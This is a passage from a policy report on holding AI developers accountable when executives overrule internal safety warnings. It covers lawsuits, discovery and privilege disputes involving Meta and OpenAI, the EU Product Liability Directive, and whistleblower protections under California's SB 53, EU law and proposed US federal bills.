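The same reply could also help the company, because a chief executive who gave a serious reason for expecting the account checks to work doesn't seem to have ignored the danger. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* advises AI companies to record their test results because they are a crucial defence in a lawsuit. In the invented case, though, the tester wrote in the last entry that nobody had tested the checks. A jury would probably be more forgiving of the decision to overrule the warning if the company had tested them first.

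The best-known American example is the Ford Pinto case. Ford knew from crash tests that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable but sold the car without the available fixes. A jury awarded a badly burned teenager $125 million in punitive damages, the judge cut this to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981. The US Supreme Court has since said that punitive damages of ten times the compensatory award or more will rarely be constitutional.

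Copyright law specifies more exactly how much a company's knowledge can add to damages. Authors and publishers suing OpenAI obtained some internal messages about its deletion of a dataset of pirated books. *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* (Currier, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg Law report that such messages could show wilful infringement, which carries damages of up to 150,000 dollars per work, compared with the normal ceiling of 30,000 dollars. Proof of what the company knew could therefore multiply the maximum by five for the same conduct.

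### Who can bring a claim

SB 53 gives victims of an AI disaster no new right to sue, since only the Attorney General can seek its penalties. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes liability provisions as part of what the state gave up to get the law passed. The law does let employees sue over retaliation, as part of its whistleblower protections.

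SB 53 also does not change existing grounds for suing, so the family could still sue for negligence or for a defective product. The law might even help them, because a company's published framework describes its assessments and who reviews them, so the family's lawyers would know which documents to request. California's rules of evidence also let a court presume negligence when a defendant broke a law designed to prevent the kind of injury that followed. A lawyer could argue that SB 53 is such a law, but overruling the safety team does not by itself break it.

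State governments can bring consumer protection claims without waiting for an injured person to come forward. Shareholders can also inspect some company records before suing in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders used this right, alleged that the board had failed to oversee safety, and settled for 237.5 million dollars in 2021. Delaware limited the right mostly to formal board materials in 2025, so shareholders would now be unlikely to find the pathogen memo unless it had reached the board.

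Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. Plaintiffs nationwide could use that claim to sue AI developers, with the usual federal discovery.

The European Union is about to strengthen its version of discovery through *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law and expressly covers software. According to Mondaq, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. A person whose delusions worsened after months of talking to a chatbot could therefore have a claim, although that harm falls outside SB 53's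 definition of catastrophic risk.

Under Article 9 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a claimant must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. The International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive* explains that the claimant may have to disclose evidence too. English and Irish companies are used to such duties, but the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that many EU member states have had very limited disclosure rules.

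Article 10 sets out when a court must presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

- The product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- Either or both may follow if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

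The company can rebut any of these presumptions. But if a developer refused to hand over the pathogen memo, the court would start by presuming that its product was defective, which is a stronger incentive to disclose than most fines.

The directive fits overruled findings less well in two other ways. Article 9 covers evidence at the company's disposal, which excludes warnings that nobody wrote down. The directive also compensates victims without adding punitive damages, so a company that knew about a defect owes no more than one that didn't. However, in most member states a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and a memo describing the defect a week before the launch would largely defeat that defence.

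A second European law, the *EU AI Liability Directive*, would have dealt with carelessness directly. The European Commission's 2022 proposal covered the burden of proof in fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Evidence that executives had rejected a warning would have been central to the case. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

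| Route | Who can sue | How they get internal documents | What knowledge adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Subpoena and discovery | Helps to prove a misleading statement |
| US negligence and product claims | Injured people and their families | Discovery | Proof of fault, and possibly punitive damages |
| US consumer protection claims | Mainly state governments | Investigation and discovery | Proof that public assurances were misleading |
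| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured people and their families | Article 9 disclosure | Evidence of the defect, but no extra damages |

### What Meta's own research did in court

The youth-harm cases against Meta are the best recent test of this design, because the company had hired social scientists to study its products and many of their findings survived. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked some of that research in 2021, and discovery later produced much more. A court filing made public in November 2025 described a 2020 study, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. One employee compared keeping quiet about the result to the behaviour of tobacco companies. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed.

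In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* reports testimony from that trial that Meta had encrypted chats by default despite internal warnings that this would make it harder to investigate child predators. This is very close to an overruled finding, though management may have had a legitimate reason to disregard the warnings, since encryption also protects the privacy of everyone who uses it, including children. A jury hears such warnings after the harm has happened, when it is easy to think the company should have listened.

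A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jurors also found malice, so they heard new evidence and decided on punitive damages, according to Fortune (2026). They added $3 million to the $3 million they had awarded in compensation. *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*, a release from the plaintiff's lawyers in National Law Review, puts Meta's share at 70 percent. Internal messages were part of the public argument around the trial. In one quoted by Common Dreams, an Instagram employee wrote, "We're basically pushers". The judge refused a new trial in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports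 that Meta has appealed.

Meta's share of that verdict was $4.2 million, a tiny sum for the company. But thousands of similar suits were pending. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won that amount from Meta, it would owe $12.6 billion.

The biggest result came in August, in the second week of a trial brought by several states in Oakland. Meta settled with 51 states and territories, agreeing to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar protections for young users (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026). EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) reports that the states had relied heavily on internal research and communications obtained through discovery. It also reports a judgment of nearly $1 billion in the New Mexico case earlier that month.

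The settlement, which needed a court's approval, would also place an independent auditor at Meta. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes an auditor with broad access and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general. METR does not have that right at Anthropic. If the auditor at Meta found that management had rejected a safety recommendation, the auditor could report it to a public official with the power to go back to court.

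It is hard to say how much of this money was due to the documents. The juries also heard from witnesses and experts, and Meta had its own reasons to end a long public trial. The documents also worked very slowly. The states sued in 2023 over products that Meta had been designing for years, and settled almost three years later. By then, an executive who overruled a safety team may well have left the company.

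### What has come out about OpenAI

The most revealing internal document from a suit against OpenAI came out of a case about the company's move away from its nonprofit origins, brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder. In an October 2025 deposition, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to the company's independent directors in 2023, in which he accused Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The directors removed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

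The memo was about a person, not a model, but it matters for safety because a safety review depends on executives telling reviewers the truth. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. It still came out in court two years later, through a lawsuit that had little to do with safety.

The suits over users' deaths are closer to the pathogen case. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They already had their son's conversations, but their allegation about what happened inside the company, that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, had first appeared in the press. OpenAI denies responsibility. More families sued that November. Futurism's *Bells Tolling* names Google and the chatbot company Character.AI as defendants in similar cases. In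 January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle several of these, including the best-known one, before a trial could make their internal documents public.

In February 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI employees had discussed the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Months before the attack, some had urged managers to tell the police. The company banned the account but decided that the case did not meet its threshold for reporting it to the police. Relatives of victims have since sued. Their lawyers can ask for a record of who recommended what, who refused and why, like the one the tester in the pathogen case would have left, but they knew to ask for it because of the *Journal*'s report.

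### Whether companies respond by writing less

Lawsuits give companies a reason to have no embarrassing documents, and the easiest way to have none is not to write them. A CNBC report, excerpted in Currier's *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (2026), warns that internal researchers' work can become a liability for their employer. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes a fear that some firms will cut back on sensitive research or restrict access to the data.

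In September 2025, current and former Meta researchers told Congress that after Haugen's leak, company lawyers had screened, changed and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, testified before a Senate committee. Meta rejected the account and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022.

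In a lawsuit by the District of Columbia, Meta handed over four documents in discovery and then demanded them back as privileged. The documents dated from between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta was already facing related lawsuits, and in them researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused Meta's demand. The *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes lawyers advising researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, partly because government investigators might use it.

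Williams relied on the crime-fraud exception, which ends the privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. The judge found only probable cause, and expressly did not decide whether Meta had actually used the advice to do wrong. Meta replied that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). An appeals court declined to overturn the orders in July 2026 (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026).

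Two Californian courts, one federal and one state, read the same four documents and kept them privileged. Berman (2026) explains in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* that the federal court would have lifted the privilege if lawyers had advised destroying evidence, but Meta still had the versions from before the lawyers' advice. The court ordered Meta to produce those versions so that the states and families could see what had changed. The state court in Los Angeles went further in Meta's favour, holding that a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research, and about whether to publish it, stays privileged as long as nobody destroys or conceals evidence.

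That last ruling leaves a large gap, because comparing versions can show that a lawyer deleted a sentence but not that a lawyer persuaded the company never to start a study.

Business groups consider much of this advice ordinary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argue in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that lawyers routinely warn employees about careless wording, and that unpredictable privilege will make clients less candid with their lawyers. They cite a guide for corporate lawyers titled *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Some of its advice is sensible, such as marking an opinion as an opinion. A tester who writes "the filter let through 11 of 220 requests" also gives a better warning than one who writes "this is negligence". But the brief supports its claim about lost candour with cases and practice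 guides, not data.

Companies have tried before to limit the records available in lawsuits. In 1985, a lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson proposed removing "deadwood" scientific studies from its files and perhaps shipping them to its British parent. Google set employees' chats to disappear after 24 hours by default and kept that setting while it faced antitrust suits.

Research on doctors is more reassuring. In 2006, Gallagher and colleagues surveyed more than 2,600 American and Canadian doctors about disclosing medical errors to patients. Canadian doctors face a much milder malpractice system, yet the two groups' attitudes and experiences were similar. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that the monthly rate of new lawsuits at the University of Michigan's hospitals fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters after the hospitals began admitting errors and offering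 compensation. That is a before-and-after comparison at one institution, and malpractice claims may have been falling anyway.

Neither study applies easily to a developer's safety team. A patient usually knows that something went wrong, so a doctor who says nothing may still face a claim, whereas people outside an AI company may not know that a warning existed. The doctors' results are a reason not to assume that liability always silences people, but Meta's four documents are closer to an AI developer's situation. They are also somewhat reassuring, because they show that the researchers wrote down what the lawyers had told them not to write.

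### When fewer records cancel out bigger damages

In the leverage model, the expected cost of overruling a finding is *r* × *v* × *a* × *C*. A new liability law that increases the damages, *C*, raises leverage only if the chance that someone writes the warning down, *r*, falls by a smaller factor. If the damages double and that chance halves, leverage stays the same.

The table uses invented figures. Launching early is again worth 40 million dollars, *v* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.5.

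| Situation | *r* | *C* | Expected cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new law | 0.9 | $500 million | $90 million | Delay |
| Damages double, staff write as before | 0.9 | $1 billion | $180 million | Delay |
| Damages double, half as many warnings on record | 0.45 | $1 billion | $90 million | Delay |
| Damages double, few warnings on record | 0.15 | $1 billion | $30 million | Launch |

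In the last row, the tougher law makes things worse, because the company launches when it would have delayed under the old law. Its decision changes at an *r* of 0.2, where the expected cost equals the 40 million gained.

A victim can sometimes win without a memo, so this overstates the problem in one respect. Under the European directive, a company may have to pay for a defect whether or not anyone warned it, so higher damages still give it a reason to build a safer filter. Engineers will also have trouble fixing a model if they can't write down what is wrong with it.

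Even a perfect record may not create enough leverage to prevent a catastrophe, though. Suppose management estimates a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that victims could trace to the model, with $20 billion in damages. The expected cost is $20 million, half of what the early launch earns. A developer worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is at most $2 million. Lawsuits give management much more reason to worry about frequent harms, such as those in the youth cases, than about rare and enormous ones.

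### Keeping the records in existence

Courts can punish a company that destroys evidence. In Epic Games' antitrust suit against Google, the judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve its disappearing chats. The jurors were allowed to assume that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case, and they found against the company that December. In the US government's case over Google's search business, another judge criticised the same practice in 2024 but imposed no penalty. The federal rule is fairly lenient. As Berman explains, it allows sanctions only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic material and cannot restore or replace it. The harshest sanctions also require that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. These sanctions do not cover warnings given over the telephone.

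Narrower legal privilege would make it harder for companies to keep safety work secret by involving lawyers. In August 2026, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the Oakland trial, considered Meta's attempt to limit Sattizahn's testimony. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which is not privileged. She still protected one document that contained only a lawyer's legal opinion, and doubted that Sattizahn's research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media.

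A statute could draw the same line in advance. Safety assessments, staff recommendations and management's replies would never be privileged, even if a lawyer edited them, but a lawyer's opinion on whether the launch is legal would stay protected. Companies would then know which documents were protected, which answers part of the Chamber of Commerce's complaint. The statute should also require companies to keep every version of these documents, since the Californian ruling depended on Meta having done so.

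Neither reform raises *r* by much unless somebody has to write the warning down in the first place. A duty to keep dissent records does this most directly, and numbered entries would let a plaintiff's lawyer notice that number 41 is missing. (Some laws keep such records out of court in return for candour, which would remove the leverage that lawsuits provide.)

Legislators could back the duty with a presumption like the one in Article 10. If a company could not produce the record for a release that later caused harm, the court would presume that safety staff had objected and that management had known. The company would then gain nothing from silence, and the expected cost in the table's last row would rise from 30 million dollars to 200 million. To be fair to companies whose staff had no objection, the law could accept a dated statement saying so, signed by the people who ran the tests.

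## Reporting to authorities anonymously and with legal protection

Suppose the company in the pathogen case asks its tester to sign a statement that nobody objected to the launch, and the tester refuses. That refusal might help a lawyer years later, but the launch is only days away. The tester could instead tell an authority now, without waiting for someone to be harmed. Of the four designs, this is the only one an employee can initiate without the company's help.

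### From a tester in Europe to the AI Office

The AI Office launched a whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can use it to report harmful practices or other violations of the AI Act. That wording seems to cover contractors and outside evaluators as well as employees. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any EU language, with supporting documents, and gives each whistleblower a secure inbox.

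The inbox lets officials ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions, which they can't do with an anonymous letter. If the tester wrote only that "the biological filter is weak and management knows", the Office could ask whether anyone had put this in writing. The tester could answer, still anonymously, that it is entry 041 in the company's dissent records. The Office could then formally request that entry, and the company would risk a fine by withholding it. The reporter can also use the inbox to follow the report's progress. The Commission's description of the tool doesn't include the number of people who have used it.

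For the tool's first eight months, people who reported breaches of the AI Act had to rely mainly on anonymity. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has also applied to such reports. It bans retaliation in almost any form, from dismissal to a bad reference. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report.

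The directive protects whistleblowers who had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it, so a sensible mistake doesn't forfeit protection. If the company dismisses a whistleblower, the court presumes retaliation unless the company proves otherwise. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same rights. The directive also protects some people who go to the press, for instance when the public faces an imminent danger.

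The directive covers only breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The pathogen case may qualify, because launching with a filter that the company's own testers consider inadequate could breach the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk.

A bigger problem is that the directive works through the national laws of EU countries. A tester in Dublin or Paris could use those laws, but one dismissed in San Francisco would probably have to sue under American law. California's new protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General and to federal authorities but doesn't mention foreign ones. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to the AI Office if the United States has no expert alternative. An insider who did so might have little protection beyond anonymity.

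### From a tester in California to the Attorney General

California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline that predates SB 53 and takes calls about all kinds of employers. The office refers each call to a suitable authority for review and possible investigation. For the pathogen memo, that authority would presumably be OES, the state agency that receives the companies' own risk summaries. But *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that SB 53 does not protect employees who report a catastrophic risk directly to OES unless they are also reporting a violation of law.

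LawAI also criticises the lack of any requirement to keep reports to the state anonymous or confidential. This slightly overstates the problem with the hotline, because an older section of the Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. But that duty ends after the review, and the law does not require anything like the European inbox. The first official figures on use should come after January 2027, when the Attorney General must begin producing yearly reports with anonymised, combined information about what covered employees have reported.

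Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous channel of their own. The company must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report.

This channel would be too slow for the pathogen case. The memo came a week before launch, so the first update could arrive three weeks after the model went out. The directors might not see the report until after the three-month delay the team wanted would have ended. The chief executive would probably see it too, unless the tester had described the launch decision as wrongdoing rather than just a mistake.

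An internal channel can be useful for slower problems. Stubben and Welch found in 2020 that American companies whose internal hotlines received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. One plausible reason is that employees use a hotline more when they trust it.

### What section 1107.1 protects

SB 53 placed its main protections for employees in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces. They apply to covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include the theft of a model that leads to damage and a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The pathogen tester clearly qualifies. LawAI thinks a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could cover only part of the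 safety team, and it thinks a court may have to decide.

A covered employee can report that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employees who are not covered can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects anyone who reports a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53, to a government agency.

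The section sets two standards of belief. To be protected against retaliation, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals such a danger or violation, meaning facts that would persuade a sensible person. To use the company's anonymous channel, an employee only has to believe it honestly, or in good faith. The tester, with 11 failures in 220 requests, meets both standards. A colleague who heard about the results over lunch and sincerely believes they reveal such a danger may meet only the second. LawAI points out that this colleague could properly use the channel and still have no claim under the section if the company worked out who sent the report and retaliated. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify the sender.

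The ban on gagging contracts is fairly strong. A frontier developer may not make, enforce or enter into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, so it breaks the law by writing such a clause, even if it never sues anyone over it. This matters because people obey clauses that no court would enforce. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a March report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Section 1107.1 also requires developers to give covered employees clear notice of their rights.

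In court, the burden of proof shifts from the tester to the company. Suppose the tester calls the hotline in March and loses the job in May. The tester must first show that the call was probably a contributing factor, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the tester anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A list of planned layoffs from February might be enough, but a bad performance review from April probably wouldn't be.

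The tester can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could stop the dismissal while the case continues. The tester need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date within months, so keeping the job could be worth more to the tester than winning damages three years later. The company may still discipline the tester for unrelated conduct.

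### Where the Californian protection runs out

Section 1107.1 protects only employees. LawAI notes that frontier companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Some long-term contractors might persuade a court that they are employees, but staff of outside evaluation organisations have a weaker case. Ganz and Koch report that legislators cut protections for these organisations from SB 53 at the last minute, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also describes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. If an outside evaluator had found the faulty filter, a confidentiality agreement could have stopped them from telling the Attorney General.

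The definition of catastrophic risk is another obstacle, because its threshold is more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. LawAI calls a threshold this high unprecedented in whistleblower law and worries that it will deter reporting, because nobody can reliably calculate such numbers for a new technology. The tester in the invented dissent record admitted being "less sure how much the help would matter to a novice". In a retaliation case, the company's lawyers would surely quote that line to argue that the tester had no reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. The tester doesn't have to be certain, but admitting doubt may still make a careful author easier to attack than an overconfident one.

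The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in that much in about 11 minutes. The employee's own lawsuit is a more serious threat, because it can bring damages, legal fees and an injunction.

Even if the right official reads the pathogen memo and believes all of it, the report may lead to no action. Launching against staff advice does not by itself violate SB 53, and LawAI sees no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene when nobody has broken the law. OES lacks clear powers to make a company change course, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The tester would therefore do better to report a violation along with the danger. For example, if the company had published a claim that its filter was reliable, the Attorney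 General could investigate that claim as a false statement.

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the federal government act on dangers that break no law. A cabinet secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days, and a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Members of the public could also report safety incidents confidentially, but officials would only have to review reports from developers. The bill's provisions on incident reports, outside verification and emergency orders don't protect an employee whose tip led to such an order. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees on 23 July.

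Supporters of SB 53 can fairly reply that Californian employees have much more protection than they had in 2025. The state's general law covers reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks that worry safety researchers come from lawful conduct. SB 53 lets a covered employee report a catastrophic risk even if no one has broken a law. Any employee can also tell the state that a company has misdescribed its safety practices, which LawAI calls a first. It also makes some sense to limit reports of lawful dangers to covered employees, who are probably best able to judge those dangers.

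Ganz and Koch, who are otherwise critical of the law, think its biggest effect may be to force California's government to build expertise in AI. The Attorney General's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. An official who understands the pathogen memo could at least call the company and ask about the account checks, which requires no special power.

### Two departures from OpenAI

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even though OpenAI required this for Kokotajlo to keep nearly two million dollars in vested equity. The company backed down after the press covered the story. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, whereas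 many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. LawAI reports that the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped convince lawmakers that they needed new legislation.

Section 1107.1 would solve only part of Kokotajlo's problem. Today, OpenAI could not use a contract to stop a covered employee from calling the Attorney General. But Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, and the section does not protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. A company could still try to pay a departing researcher not to speak publicly, although the agreement would have to allow reports to the authorities.

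The dismissal of a senior OpenAI safety executive in January 2026 is harder to judge from outside because the accounts conflict. Sayidali and colleagues write that the executive was dismissed within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the departure was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive flatly denies.

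Section 1107.1 probably doesn't apply to the executive, because ordinary child-safety concerns fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The executive could still use the general whistleblower law, but only by showing a reasonable belief that the company was breaking some law. If section 1107.1 did apply, the executive could point to the timing as evidence that the objections had contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the executive for the alleged discrimination alone.

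### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. Since 2022 it has protected employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is legal. They must usually try to tell the employer first. LawAI notes that the law can cover significant harm to a single person. Illinois has had a similar rule for employees since January 2025, which requires only a good-faith belief, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states. An employee in Chicago could therefore be protected for reporting a chatbot that endangers a few vulnerable users, while a colleague in San Francisco would need to find a violation of law.

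These general laws apply alongside the two states' new AI statutes. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists whistleblower protections among the features that the California, New York and Illinois frameworks share with a federal draft.

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with senators from both parties in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or a suitable person inside the company. The protection would cover reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger.

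Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided after 180 days, the person could ask for a jury trial in federal court. A successful complainant would get their job back, double their lost pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. Contracts could not waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration, which companies often prefer because it is private.

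Some of the most detailed criticisms of the bill come from its supporters. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. In the pathogen case, the company would argue that its account checks were an appropriate response and that the tester therefore had nothing to report. Gitau and colleagues think the wording would make whistleblowers prove both that there was a danger and that the response was inadequate. They may overstate this, since the bill also protects someone who "reasonably believes" that the response was inadequate. But a nervous employee would still have to predict how a court would read a new phrase, and deleting it would do little harm.

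Gitau and colleagues' other amendments address pressures common in the AI industry. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person doing the work, so it would not cover an evaluator such as Transluce, whose staff OpenAI does not pay. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a company's AI system under a written agreement. They would also protect visa status, because some foreign employees have only 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. They propose fining companies that retaliate up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue.

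The bill's treatment of equity is also unclear. Double back pay may not replace shares like Kokotajlo's, and Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court could find the value of a private company's shares too speculative to award. They suggest adding one sentence that expressly lists taking back equity as a form of retaliation.

Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no action on S. 1792 since its referral to a Senate committee in May 2025, though Senator Chuck Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chair in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens of other amendments to that bill that the Senate ordered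 to "lie on the table", which means senators can call them up later but don't have to. The whistleblower amendment had not yet received a vote when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it on 20 August.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft, puts whistleblower protections in the same subtitle as transparency and independent verification. Sayidali and colleagues praise the draft's protections, though less warmly than S. 1792. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of this draft, would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Section 1107.1 might survive because whistleblower protection is not on that list, but with fewer state duties on developers, employees would have fewer kinds of violations to report.

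| Law or bill | Status | Who gets protection | Dangers that they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Has applied to AI Act reports since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and many others | Those that involve a breach of the Act or defeat its purpose |
| California, section 1107.1 | In force since January 2026 | Covered employees | Catastrophic risks, even if lawful |
| New York's general law | In force | Employees and individual contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, even if lawful |
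| Illinois's general law | In force | Employees | Substantial and specific dangers, even if lawful |
| S. 1792 | In committee | Employees and contractors | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| Defence-bill amendment | Awaiting a vote in August 2026 | Employees and contractors | Nearly the same as S. 1792 |

### What happens to people who report

Most of the evidence comes from other industries. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) picked 30 whistleblowers at random from public lists of notable cases. The 30 cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, using news reports, interviews and academic sources to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the outcome.

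Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers studied suffered retaliation. This figure is a range because the sources left some cases unclear. Reporting hurt the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent. Half went first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually reported to an outsider. In at least 40 percent of cases, doubt that anyone would act on the report was a reason to stay silent.

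These numbers probably don't describe a typical whistleblower, because the lists contain well-known cases in which the report succeeded. They omit employees who complained, got nowhere and quietly left. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, but the lists probably underrepresent anonymous whistleblowers, who rarely become well known. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 37 to 75 percent. The study is better evidence that retaliation is a serious risk than of how often it happens.

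In a survey of frontier AI company employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, all respondents were "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't report how many people answered, and employees who respond to a whistleblowing group may be unusually worried. Still, the result fits the gap in Californian law, where the Attorney General may understand a concern but have no clear power to act on it.

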